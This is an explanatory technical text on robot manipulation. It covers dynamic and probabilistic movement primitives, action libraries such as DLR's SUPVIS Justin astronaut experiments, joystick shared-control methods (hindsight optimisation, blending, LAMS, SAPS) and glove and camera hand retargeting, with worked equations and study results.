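$$\tau\dot z = \alpha_z\bigl(\beta_z(g-y)-z\bigr)+f, \qquad \tau\dot y = z.$$

Here $z$ is the velocity multiplied by $\tau$, and $\tau$ sets how long the movement takes. The constants $\alpha_z$ and $\beta_z$ set the spring's strength and damping, and $f$ is the learned push, called the forcing term. Ijspeert and colleagues use $\alpha_z = 25$ and $\beta_z = \alpha_z/4$. With this ratio and no forcing term, the position approaches the goal without overshooting.

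The spring alone can produce only one shape of movement, with an abrupt start. With $\tau$ at 1 second and the goal 0.30 metres away, the initial acceleration would be $25 \times 6.25 \times 0.30 \approx 47$ metres per second squared, almost five times that of gravity. The forcing term has to reduce this initial acceleration and then shape the rest of the movement.

To do this, the forcing term needs a measure of how far the movement has progressed. The method uses a phase variable $x$ instead of a clock:

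$$\tau\dot x = -\alpha_x x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = e^{-\alpha_x t/\tau}.$$

The phase starts at 1 and falls towards 0. With the standard setting $\alpha_x = \alpha_z/3$, it reaches 0.43 after a tenth of a second and is below 0.02 after half a second. Software can slow or nearly stop the phase mid-movement, which it can't do with time.

The forcing term is

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i \psi_i(x)\,w_i}{\sum_i \psi_i(x)}\;x\,(g-y_0), \qquad \psi_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

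Each $\psi_i$ is a Gaussian basis function, a bump of width $\sigma_i$ that is close to 1 when the phase is near $c_i$ and close to 0 elsewhere. The weight $w_i$ sets the push during that stretch of the movement. The fraction averages the weights of the active bumps, so the push changes smoothly. The factor $x$ makes the push fade, so only the spring acts at the end and the plan is guaranteed to settle on $g$. The last factor, the distance from the start $y_0$ to the goal, makes the push grow with the length of the reach.

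One demonstration is enough to find the weights. Its first position gives $y_0$, its last gives $g$, and its duration gives $\tau$. The software then puts the recorded positions, velocities and accelerations into the spring equation and solves for the push that would have produced them:

$$f_{\text{target}} = \tau^2\ddot y_{\text{demo}} - \alpha_z\bigl(\beta_z(g-y_{\text{demo}})-\tau\dot y_{\text{demo}}\bigr).$$

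At the start of a smooth reach, the velocity and the acceleration are both zero. In the example above, $f_{\text{target}}$ is then about −47, just enough to cancel the spring. To match these values over the whole movement, the software computes each weight separately:

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_t \psi_i(t)\,\xi(t)\,f_{\text{target}}(t)}{\sum_t \psi_i(t)\,\xi(t)^2}, \qquad \xi(t) = x(t)\,(g-y_0).$$

This is a least-squares fit in which the moments when bump $i$ is active count most. A bump narrow enough to cover only the first instant would get a weight of $-47/0.30$, or about −156.

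The tutorial survey *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2021) fits ten such bumps to a smooth reach of one second. Ten weights, a start, a goal and a duration then replace the thousand numbers in a recording with one position per millisecond. When a robot has many joints, each has its own weights, but they all share one phase and so stay in step. Ijspeert and colleagues used this arrangement to teach a tennis forehand, a backhand and a drumming pattern to a humanoid robot with 30 degrees of freedom.

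### Replaying a reach to a new goal

Suppose a person records a reach from 0 to 0.30 metres, and the hand is at 0.12 metres when half the time has passed. The mug now stands at 0.40 metres. The software keeps the weights and changes only $g$. The new reach is longer by the factor

$$k = \frac{0.40-0}{0.30-0} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

If $y$ satisfies the old equation, then $ky$ satisfies the new one, because every term, including the forcing term, is multiplied by $k$. The hand is therefore at 0.16 metres at the halfway time, and it reaches 0.40 metres at the time it previously reached 0.30. Its velocities and accelerations also rise by a third, so the robot may be unable to perform the longer motion if the original recording already ran close to the motors' limits. Doubling $\tau$ would keep the path and halve the velocities.

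Ijspeert and colleagues showed the value of the scaling factor, $g-y_0$, with a handwritten letter "a" recorded on a digitizing tablet. When they moved the end point far away, the equation produced a larger "a". When they moved it the same way without the scaling factor, the result looked almost like a "u".

The goal can change during the movement. In another demonstration, a robot arm had begun to put a cup on a coaster when someone moved the coaster to the right. The software updated $g$, and the arm went to the new place without stopping to plan again. This is an improvement over teach and playback, but a camera or a person must supply the correct goal.

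### When the start and goal nearly coincide

The same scaling can go badly wrong. Suppose a robot lifts a mug 20 centimetres to clear a glass, then sets it down on a tray 1 millimetre higher than where it started. If the next tray is 2 centimetres above the start, the vertical scaling factor is $k = 0.020/0.001 = 20$, and the planned lift is 4 metres. If the tray is 1 centimetre below the start, $k$ is −10, and the planned path goes 2 metres down, through the counter. If the tray is level with the start, the forcing term is zero, so the mug is not lifted and hits the glass.

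All three plans end at the correct height. A supervisor who checks only the destination would approve them, so a useful preview has to show the whole path.

Ijspeert and colleagues suggest replacing $g-y_0$ in the forcing term with the full range of the recorded movement, here 0.20 metres. The lift then stays close to 20 centimetres, but the movement no longer scales exactly with the distance. A survey, *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026), describes a 2008 variant that moves the distance from the forcing term to a separate term that fades with the phase. Aligning one axis with the line from start to goal also helps, because the distance along that axis is then small only if the whole movement ends near where it began.

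### Obstacles and contact

The equation contains a start, a goal and a phase, but no term for a glass in the arm's path. To make the arm avoid the glass, an engineer has to add a coupling term, which changes the planned movement, and a sensor has to locate the glass. Ijspeert and colleagues adapted their coupling term from a model of how people walk around obstacles. It turns the movement sideways by an amount that depends on the angle between the direction of travel and the direction of the obstacle. With their settings, the effect is strongest when the obstacle is 9 degrees off course. It drops to zero when the obstacle is straight ahead, but returns with the slightest deviation. They say the choice of coupling term is critical and often has to suit the particular purpose.

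The equation also has no information about whether the arm has followed the plan. In a simulation, they held a moving mass still from 0.35 to 0.9 seconds after the start. Without a coupling term, the plan runs on towards the goal, and the mass makes a dangerous jump when it comes free. Their remedy slows the whole equation down according to the error $e$ between the planned and the actual position:

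$$\tau = 1 + 10{,}000\,e^2.$$

With positions in metres, a steady lag of 1 centimetre halves the speed, and a lag of 5 centimetres divides it by 26. When the mass was free again, the movement resumed roughly where it had stopped.

Contact forces need similar treatment. If a shelf is 1 centimetre higher than the goal, the planned path ends inside it, and the arm keeps pressing on the shelf until the path changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Skills Using Compliant Movement Primitives* (2020) adds a coupling term that changes the path in response to such forces. A teleoperator with force feedback would feel the shelf and stop, but a recording of the operator's positions doesn't include that reaction.

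### What several demonstrations add

One demonstration can't show which parts of a movement need to be precise. A person who puts a mug between two glasses ten times may take paths several centimetres apart but end within a few millimetres of the same spot. A dynamic movement primitive can average the ten recordings and replay the result, but the average doesn't show where the recordings differed.

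A probabilistic movement primitive also keeps the spread. It writes the position directly as a weighted sum of bumps and treats the weights as random, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ estimated from the demonstrations:

$$y(t) = \phi(t)^{\mathsf T} w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma), \qquad \operatorname{Var}\,y(t) = \phi(t)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,\phi(t).$$

The vector $\phi(t)$ contains the heights of the bumps at time $t$. A controller can hold the arm firmly where the variance is small and let it give way where the variance is large.

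The covariance also changes how a movement adapts. Suppose the demonstrations end at 0.30 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and pass through 0.12 metres at the halfway time, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If the two positions have a correlation of 0.5, the best estimate for the halfway position of a reach to 0.40 metres is

$$0.12 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.02}{0.05} \times (0.40-0.30) = 0.14 \text{ metres}.$$

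Fixed scaling gave 0.16. The new figure reflects what the people in the demonstrations tended to do, so its quality depends on the sample. Three recordings are too few to estimate a correlation well, and for a goal far outside the demonstrated range, the figure depends on a pattern that nobody has shown to hold there.

### From recordings to a library

To turn a continuous recording of someone tidying a kitchen into an action library, someone must divide it into separate actions, name each one and store the conditions for its use.

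Software can use the movement itself to find many of the places to cut a recording. Ijspeert and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of a single movement where its speed crosses 2 per cent of its peak. A change of direction or a contact can also mark a boundary. These rules detect physical events, which don't always match the pieces a person would want to call up. When a hand pauses above a shelf, for example, the person may have finished a "lift" or may be looking for a free space.

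The weights can help name recorded actions. Because they don't depend on the size or speed of a movement, two recordings of the same action should have similar weights. Ijspeert and colleagues tested this with 26 single-stroke letters, each drawn five times. They labelled each drawing with the letter of the drawing whose weights best matched its own, and 113 of the 130 labels (87 per cent) were correct. Dynamic time warping, a standard way to compare movements made at different speeds, scored 79 per cent. When they enlarged some of the drawings, its score fell to 25 per cent, while the score from the weights hardly changed. But some errors were strange, such as a "J" identified as an "S", so a person would still have to check the names in a library.

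An operator can tell from a name what an action is for. The software also needs preconditions, facts that must hold before the action starts, and effects, facts that should hold afterwards. For "place mug on shelf", the preconditions might be that the gripper holds the mug, the cupboard is open and the shelf has a free space. The effects are that the mug is on the shelf and the gripper is empty. If the gripper is empty at the start, the software rejects the action or looks for another whose effect is "gripper holds mug". This lets the software put "open cupboard", "pick up mug" and "place mug" in order, although nobody recorded them as one sequence.

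These checks use the robot's stored description of the scene. If the mug slips out of the gripper and no sensor detects it, the preconditions for "place mug" still appear to hold, so the robot carries out the placing motion with an empty gripper.

### A library of table-tennis strokes

When several stored movements are possible, software can choose the one recorded in the most similar situation or blend several. Mülling, Kober and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Select and Generalize Striking Movements in Robot Table Tennis*, tested blending on a ceiling-mounted, seven-joint arm holding a racket. A teacher guided the arm by hand through 25 strokes. The software divided each stroke into drawing back, hitting, following through and returning to rest, making the cuts where the racket met the ball and where the arm stopped or changed direction.

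The standard primitive ends at rest, which is no use for hitting a ball. Mülling and colleagues therefore gave the spring a moving goal, so that the racket reached the right place with the right velocity. With each stroke they stored the position and velocity of the racket at the hit. For every new ball, cameras measured the flight, the software predicted where and when to hit it, and each stored stroke $i$ received a weight $\gamma_i$ for that situation $s$. The movement was the weighted average

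$$\pi(s) = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i(s)\,\pi_i(s)}{\sum_i \gamma_i(s)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the movement that stroke $i$ would produce. After each ball, the software adjusted the weights according to how close to the target the ball had landed.

| Balls served by | Practice | Returned before | Returned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, changing direction | 150 balls | 69% | 97% |
| Launcher, fixed on a difficult spot | 60 balls | 0% | 79% |
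| A person | one hour of play | 74.4% | 88% |

The robot covered only its forehand side and ignored balls it couldn't reach, and the test in the first row used 30 balls, so 97 per cent means about one miss. Even so, the gain on the difficult spot shows how much the choice of strokes matters, since the robot initially returned no balls there with the same 25 recordings. In a separate simulation with 300 stored strokes, individual strokes succeeded between 23 and 89 per cent of the time. An untrained blend succeeded 67 per cent of the time, less often than the best single stroke, and practice on 1,000 balls raised this to 94 per cent. Training reduced the weights of about 27 per cent of the strokes to zero, and these had succeeded only 30 per cent of the time on average. A library that weights all its entries equally will keep using such poor recordings.

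A blend is harder to inspect than a single stored action. In one simulated test, the software mixed eight strokes on average, so someone who had watched and approved all 25 recordings would not have seen the movement the robot made. Blending also assumes that a movement halfway between two good ones is good. This is reasonable for neighbouring strokes, but the average of one path to the left of a glass and another to the right goes through the glass. Blending also cannot produce a stroke unlike anything in the library. Mülling and colleagues compare this to the Fosbury flop, a high-jump technique that no mixture of earlier jumps would have produced.

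A stroke is over in a fraction of a second, too quickly for the opponent to correct it. Software therefore rejected any stroke that would exceed the arm's joint limits, and it could stop the arm if the racket came too close to the table. Mülling and colleagues report that they never needed these precautions, because the blended strokes stayed within the range of the demonstrations.

### Actions offered to astronauts

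In three sessions run by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in 2017 and 2018, astronauts on the International Space Station used a tablet to choose actions for Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot in a simulated Martian solar farm in Germany. The experiment, SUPVIS Justin, rehearsed a mission in which a crew orbiting Mars directs robots on the surface. In *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues (2019) explain that controlling the robots from Earth would add signal delays of 6 to 42 minutes, while a crew in orbit could get a response quickly.

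The robot's library stored actions with the objects they applied to. A solar panel, for example, could have its own actions for inspection or cleaning, and a new type of panel could inherit them. Each action had a header listing its parameters, preconditions and effects, and a body that translated the action into operations for the robot's arms, hands and base. The bodies were programmed sequences, not recordings of a person. Different robots could share a library because each could carry out the operations in its own way.

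The robot first identified the objects around it and recorded their state. Its software then checked which of the actions stored with those objects were currently feasible. It showed the astronaut each feasible action with its name, effects and any settings. The astronaut chose one, and the robot planned the movement. If it found no physically possible way to carry out the action, it looked for another combination of steps.

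Three astronauts took part in the first session, on 25 August 2017. DLR's *Over to you, Justin!* (2017) reports that one of them, Paolo Nespoli, sent the robot instructions by tablet. According to DLR, setting up was difficult, but the system ran more smoothly from the second test procedure onwards. The astronauts completed inspection tasks, including some they had not trained for before their flight. Schmaus and colleagues credit the menu, which guided the astronauts towards the next useful step. In the second session, on 2 March 2018, Scott Tingle had the robot clean a solar panel. This time the operator had to adjust the settings of some actions as well as choose the right ones. The last session, on 17 August 2018, included a simulated emergency. DLR's *So far and yet so near* (2018) describes how smoke rose from a satellite receiver that Alexander Gerst was building with the robot, and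 he had to act quickly.

Success in untrained tasks is good evidence that the menu was easy to use. It is weaker evidence that the robot could handle unfamiliar objects, because the robot relied on knowledge that engineers had stored in advance. Schmaus and colleagues contrast their approach with Kontur-2, an experiment in which cosmonauts steered robots on Earth with a force-feedback joystick. Direct steering worked well in situations nobody had prepared for, but it requires a stable link with a delay that stays under a second and varies very little. Kontur-2's direct radio link also lasted only 8 minutes at a time.

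An operator who chooses one action at a time can check each result before the next step. In Avatar-EXPLORE, a 2009 Canadian experiment, an astronaut instead sent a rover a file with a whole sequence of commands and could not intervene afterwards.

The menu can also make the robot's mistakes harder to notice. It corresponds to level 2 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer works out the options and the person decides. If the robot mistakes a dusty panel for a clean one, "clean panel" may not appear on the tablet, and the astronaut has to spot the dust in the camera picture and realise that the action is missing.

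## Joysticks and shared control, since 2013

When no stored action fits the task, someone has to steer the arm, often with a joystick. A joystick has two axes, or three if the handle twists, but placing a gripper at any position and angle takes six numbers, and opening or closing it takes a seventh. Gloves, headsets and leader arms provide enough inputs by tracking the operator's hand or arm, but they are of little use to someone who can't move either freely.

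### Switching modes

A joystick operator controls a few of the arm's movements at a time and presses a button to switch modes. One mode might move the gripper forwards and sideways, another might raise and turn it, and a third might tilt it. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) used a commercial assistive arm with three such modes. The operator has to alternate between modes to lower a fork to a plate while turning its tip downwards. In interviews that Javdani and colleagues cite, people who owned assistive arms generally didn't try to eat with them because it took too much effort.

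Software can choose the mode instead. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier attempts. One method calculated which switch would save the most time, but the calculation becomes too large for an arm with many joints. Another picked the mode in which the operator's next push would best reveal which object they wanted. A third divided each task into phases, and engineers had to write the joystick settings for each phase by hand.

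LAMS uses a language model to choose which movements the joystick controls. The software describes in words where each object lies relative to the gripper, and the model then selects one movement from a short list for each of the stick's four directions. Pushing the stick up, for example, can move the gripper forwards, raise it, tilt it up or open it. The model chooses at the start of the task and again whenever the operator pauses for 1.5 seconds. A screen shows the current settings, and the operator can change any of them with a button. A second language model turns these corrections into written rules, which the software includes in later requests.

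Ten people aged 21 to 25, most with little experience of robot arms, tested LAMS on two tasks: opening a bottle and pouring its contents into a bowl, and putting a book on a shelf. They attempted each task three times, with the objects in new places, and used four methods in each attempt. The table gives the average number of manual switches in the third attempt. The rounded figures are calculated from percentages in the paper.

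| Method | Pouring | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of movements | about 13 | about 9 |
| Hand-written phases | about 8 | about 7 |
| Language model without learned rules | about 7 | about 8 |
| LAMS | 3.9 | 3.3 |

In the first attempt, LAMS users had needed 7.5 and 6.3 switches. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the same participants improved much less with the language model that had no rules. More participants chose LAMS than any other method as the easiest and most satisfying to use. However, Tao and colleagues did not analyse completion times, and pressing fewer buttons may not have made the work faster, because the operator has to pause to get a new setting. LAMS also often offered the wrong setting for rotations. It was right 80 per cent of the time when participants needed to tilt the gripper up or down, but only 50 per cent when they needed to roll it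 and 40 per cent when they needed to turn it left or right.

With automatic switching, the same push of the stick can also have a different effect a moment later. In the first pouring attempt, the model without rules wrongly mapped the stick to opening or closing the gripper 6.7 times on average, and LAMS did so 3.7 times. Participants corrected these settings, but someone who pushed the stick without checking the screen could have dropped the bottle.

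### Working out the goal

With mode switching, the person still controls every movement. Under shared control, which many papers call shared autonomy, the computer contributes movements too. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides the computer's work into estimating what the person wants, planning how to achieve it, and combining the plan with the person's command.

Suppose that two cups stand in front of the gripper, one to the left and one to the right. The software starts with a belief of 0.5 in each and updates it after every push of the stick by Bayes' rule:

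$$P(g\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(u\mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

Here $P(g)$ is the belief in goal $g$ before the push, and $P(u\mid g)$ is the probability that someone with that goal would make the push $u$. If the push is four times as likely for the left cup, the belief in the left cup becomes

$$\frac{4\times 0.5}{4\times 0.5+1\times 0.5}=0.8.$$

A second push of the same kind raises it to $3.2/3.4$, or about 0.94.

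The ratio of four comes from a model of how people steer in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015). The model assumes that a person roughly minimises some quantity, such as the distance left to travel. The probability of a push then falls exponentially with how much it adds to that quantity beyond what the best push would. If a push adds nothing extra on the way to the left cup but 1.39 units on the way to the right cup, it is $e^{1.39}$, or about four, times as likely when the person is heading for the left cup.

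The software counts only the person's pushes as evidence of which cup they want. If it also counted the arm's own movements, moving the arm towards the left cup would raise its estimate that the person wanted that cup, even without another push from the person.

Even with this precaution, the robot's belief in one goal can become too strong. After ten pushes for the left cup, the odds are about a million to one, and a person who changed their mind would need ten opposite pushes to bring the odds back to even. Fu, Xu and colleagues limit the belief in any goal to 0.95 in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026). The odds then never exceed 19 to 1, so three opposite pushes are enough to reverse them.

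### Blending two commands

In *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) described the combination of the two commands as a blend. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average:

$$u=(1-a)\,u_{\text{human}}+a\,u_{\text{robot}}.$$

The weight $a$ runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the computer does. It usually depends on the computer's confidence in its prediction of the goal. One measure of confidence from Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments is $\max(0,\,1-d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest target and $D$ is the distance at which help begins.

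Let $D$ be 20 centimetres and let $a$ equal the confidence. The person pushes straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second, and the computer's command towards the left cup is 6 centimetres a second to the left and 8 forwards. At 15 centimetres from the cup, $a$ is 0.25 and the arm moves 1.5 centimetres a second to the left and 9.5 forwards. At 5 centimetres, with the same commands, $a$ is 0.75 and the arm moves 4.5 centimetres a second to the left and 8.5 forwards.

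The formula is simple, but *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that choosing the weight is usually the hard part. A good value depends on the task, the person's skill and preferences, and the computer's uncertainty. The formula also doesn't check where the combined movement leads, so two movements that are safe on their own can combine into a collision, as with blended recordings.

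### An object that is not on the list

Suppose the person wants a bowl that sits to the left of both cups, but the software's list of goals includes only the cups. A push towards the bowl might have a probability of 0.08 for someone who wants the left cup and 0.02 for someone who wants the right one. Neither cup explains the push well, but Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list, and the ratio is again four to one, so two pushes raise the belief in the left cup to 0.94, as before.

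Once the gripper has passed the left cup, further pushes to the left point away from both cups and hardly change the belief. If $a$ is 0.8, the person pushes left at 10 centimetres a second and the computer's command is 10 to the right, the arm moves at

$$0.2\times(-10)+0.8\times 10=6 \text{ centimetres a second}$$

to the right, against the person's push.

One remedy is to add "none of these" as a possible goal, under which any push has a moderate probability, say 0.25. If all three possibilities start at one third, the belief in "none of these" rises to 0.71 after one push towards the bowl and 0.90 after two. The software can then set $a$ to zero and let the person steer, though it still can't help with the bowl.

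### Helping before the goal is certain

Software that helps only after reaching a confidence threshold may start too late. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues (2017), such software first reached its threshold after an average of 29.4 seconds and helped for only 31 per cent of the time.

Their method from 2015 doesn't need to settle on one goal. It treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which some of the relevant facts, here the person's goal, are hidden. Solving such a problem exactly takes too much computation. The software therefore uses an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the goal will become known straight after the next movement. For each possible movement $m$, it calculates the expected cost

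$$Q(m)=\sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(m),$$

where $Q_g(m)$ is the cost of making that movement now and then taking the best route to goal $g$. It looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost and counts a departure from the person's push as an extra cost. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) compares the arrangement to parts connected in series, because the person's input goes into the computer's decision. In blending, the two commands run in parallel until the formula combines them.

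Suppose the cups are 30 centimetres ahead of the gripper, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. Far from any object, the software combines movements towards each goal, weighted by the goal's probability. When each cup has a probability of 0.5, the sideways movements cancel and the software moves the gripper forwards at 95 per cent of full speed. When the left cup's probability reaches 0.8, the software adds a leftward movement at 19 per cent of full speed. If the gripper is directly between the cups and their probabilities are equal, the movements cancel and the software leaves the next move to the person.

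Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in 2015. Ten people with experience in robotics each used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joysticks less. They leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), but with so few people this was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant said they were faster with hindsight optimisation but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

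The participants also differed in how they steered. Some who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and made only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often steered against the computer's movements, which suggests that the robot was approaching the object in a way they wouldn't have chosen.

The feeding study used a harder task. Twenty-three able-bodied people tried to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a two-axis joystick with three modes. They made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. They were faster and more successful with hindsight optimisation than with blending or direct teleoperation, though its advantage over blending in success was only just significant. This time they also preferred it to blending. Turning the fork downwards was the slowest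 part and came at the start, before the blending software's confidence was high enough for it to help. Users may be more willing to give up some control when the computer takes over the part they find difficult.

Full autonomy was fastest, but the robot chose the bite, and one participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With hindsight optimisation, if the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the software kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it. Users who shared control did not blame the algorithm for such errors, whereas five of the eight users whose autonomous robot missed a bite did. Operators who don't recognise a mistake as the software's may be less likely to report it.

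### Adding the operator's gaze

People usually look at an object before they reach for it. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) combine gaze with joystick movements to update the estimated probability that each goal is the one the operator intends. An eye tracker on the monitor records gaze, and the software uses the data only when the eyes rest on one place for at least a tenth of a second.

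The computer's share of control depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the belief is spread over the $n$ possible goals:

$$\hat H=-\frac{\sum_g P(g)\log P(g)}{\log n}.$$

In the example with two cups, $\hat H$ is 1 at the start, 0.72 after one push and 0.32 after two. The software uses model predictive control: it plans ten steps ahead and looks for the path with the lowest penalty. It multiplies the distance from the person's commanded position by $\hat H$ and the distance from the likely goals by $1-\hat H$, so the computer gradually gains control as the goal becomes clearer. The path must also stay within limits on speed, height and distance from obstacles. Because the software checks the combined movement against these limits, it avoids the main danger of simple blending.

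Twenty participants took three items from a box in a set order, twice with each of three control methods. Each item took an average of 4.4 seconds with the system, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two other predictive controllers. Compared with the faster of those two, the system reduced retrieval time by 61 per cent, joystick input by 60 per cent and the length of the gripper's path by 44 per cent.

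These gains are large, but both baselines used distance to decide how to help. The slower one was easily drawn towards the wrong item in a crowded box, and the better one left the person to steer until the gripper was close to a known target. The experiment didn't include plain teleoperation or test how much of the benefit came from gaze. The system also had a complete list of six possible goals, and participants controlled only the gripper's position. They rated their sense of control with the system at 5.65 out of 7, about the same as the 5.80 they gave the better baseline.

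### Goals and skills that the software generates

Fu and colleagues address the missing bowl problem with a particle filter, which keeps a changing set of weighted guesses. A language model takes a description of the scene and outputs possible goals, such as "open the oven" or "pick up the sponge". After the person opens the oven, the model may add "put food in the oven".

The software requests many suggestions at once and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops examining them when it estimates that the next suggestion has at most a 5 per cent chance of containing a new goal. This estimate is the number of goals suggested only once, divided by the number of suggestions examined. If 20 suggestions include one goal that appears only once, the estimate is 5 per cent. The software then drops the goals that appeared only once, so it may discard a correct but unusual guess.

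For each remaining goal, the software compares the direction of the person's push with the movement the robot would make towards that goal. If the push is more than 90 degrees away from every such movement, the software stops helping and reports to the language model that its guesses did not fit. This test can miss an unlisted object. For example, a push towards an unlisted bowl 60 degrees to the left of the nearest cup would pass as a possible push towards the cup. The consequences are milder than in the earlier example, though, because the software helps only when its confidence score for a goal exceeds 0.8, and even then $a$ is just 0.1. The person always controls the gripper's opening and closing.

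The robot also builds its own action library. If it has no skill for a goal, the operator steers the robot through the whole task, and the language model uses a recording of the movement to write a program for next time. Later corrections lead to new versions of the program. Unlike an astronaut choosing from Rollin' Justin's menu, the operator may be using an action that no engineer has tested.

Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks in three scenes. The robot started with suitable skills for two scenes and none for the third. By the third run of that last scene, every trial succeeded. Overall, participants succeeded about as often and took about as long as with plain teleoperation, but they used the joystick for less time. Eleven of the 12 preferred the new system to the alternatives. The improvement over repeated runs is encouraging, but participants repeated the third scene only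 with this system, which gave its later runs an advantage over the other methods. The experimenters also put printed markers on the objects so that recognition errors would not affect the comparison.

### Steering a trained policy

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blends the person's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model. The model gets its goal from a written instruction, so the software doesn't have to infer it from the joystick. While the person leaves the stick alone, $a$ is 1 and the robot acts by itself, so it keeps moving unsupervised if the person looks away. In Fu and colleagues' system, $a$ is normally 0 and the person steers.

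SAPS has three rules for what happens when the person moves the stick. Under takeover, $a$ drops to 0. Under equal blending it is 0.5. The agreement rule uses the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

$$a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}.$$

If the person's and the robot's commands point the same way, the robot keeps almost all the control. The two share control equally when the commands are at right angles, and the person gets almost all of it when the commands are opposite. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses a related rule while a person corrects a learned policy, and gives the person more control when the policy is uncertain or the person's push is strong.

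Fourteen able-bodied people tested SAPS in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched the arm through a webcam and had 50 seconds for each attempt.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Time with the person steering (real arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
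| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |

The policy almost always failed on these tasks alone, but it was useful once a person could guide it past its mistakes. The best result on the real arm came from takeover, which doesn't blend the person's commands with the policy's. In simulation, equal blending was no better than teleoperation, probably because one task required the person to directly oppose the policy's commands for a long time, and equally weighted opposite commands cancel.

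SAPS did much worse with users in Fu and colleagues' own comparison. Eight of the 12 participants ranked it last, and some complained that it often resisted their inputs. The two studies used different tasks, and each team tested its own system against a rival's, so neither result establishes how well SAPS would work elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can fail when the policy is confident but wrong, and that blending two conflicting commands can steer the arm into an obstacle.

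They also tested SAPS at the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who steered with large joysticks and buttons by moving his shoulders. He was already an expert at controlling robots but had no training with SAPS. He finished the real tasks 15.5 per cent faster with SAPS than with teleoperation and succeeded just as often. Yet he rated the workload on the real arm higher with all three SAPS rules and ranked teleoperation first. More practice with SAPS might have changed his mind.

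## Data gloves, headsets and leader arms

An operator with a glove, headset or leader arm moves the robot by moving their own hand. But a robot's arm and hand differ from a person's in size and joints, so each device has to translate the movement, and each does it differently.

### Gloves and retargeting

Data gloves came into use in the 1980s. The best known, VPL Research's DataGlove, had optical fibres along the fingers. When a finger bent, light leaked out of the fibre, and a sensor converted the loss into an angle. A magnetic tracker on the back of the hand measured its position and orientation. Later gloves use other sensors, and some systems use cameras instead of a glove to estimate the hand's pose.

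Copying the finger angles to a robot hand rarely works, because the robot may have only three or four fingers, and they may be longer than human ones and have fewer joints. The angles that bring a person's thumb and index finger together can leave the robot's fingertips a centimetre apart, so a pen between them falls. Retargeting calculates robot joint angles that match the important features of the human pose, usually the fingertip positions.

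DexPilot (2020) and AnyTeleop (2023) both retarget hand movements seen by cameras. AnyTeleop looks for the joint angles $q$ that solve

$$\min_q\ \sum_i \lVert \alpha v_i - f_i(q)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert q-q_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2, \qquad q_{\min}\le q\le q_{\max}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a vector between two points on the person's hand, such as from the wrist to the tip of the index finger, and $f_i(q)$ is the matching vector on the robot's hand. The factor $\alpha$ accounts for the difference in size between the two hands. The second term discourages sudden jumps from the previous angles $q_{\text{prev}}$, and the limits keep every joint within its range.

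Suppose the person pinches a pen, and the best fit leaves the robot's thumb and index finger each 1 centimetre off target, in opposite directions away from each other. With distances in centimetres, these errors add only $1^2+1^2=2$ to the sum, but the gap is 2 centimetres wide. DexPilot therefore also compares vectors from fingertip to fingertip. When the person's fingertips come close together, it sets the target gap to almost zero and greatly increases the weight on that vector. With a weight of 200, the 2-centimetre gap would add 800 to the sum, so the software closes the pinch even if the other fingers end up slightly out of place. However, the robot may also close its fingers when the operator meant to stop just short of touching.

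Camera-based systems also lose track of fingers hidden behind an object. Gloves avoid that problem, but according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they typically need calibration as well as retargeting.

*DEX-Mouse* (Koh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler mapping. The device straps to the operator's palm and measures how far each finger has closed. The robot's finger then closes by the same fraction of its own range. If the operator bends a finger 30 degrees out of a possible 90, a robot joint with a range of 60 degrees bends by 20. This needs no calibration for each operator, and the same device can drive different robot hands. However, the mapping doesn't check whether the fingertips meet, so the operator has to watch the robot's fingers and adjust. The device also doesn't measure how far the fingers spread sideways.

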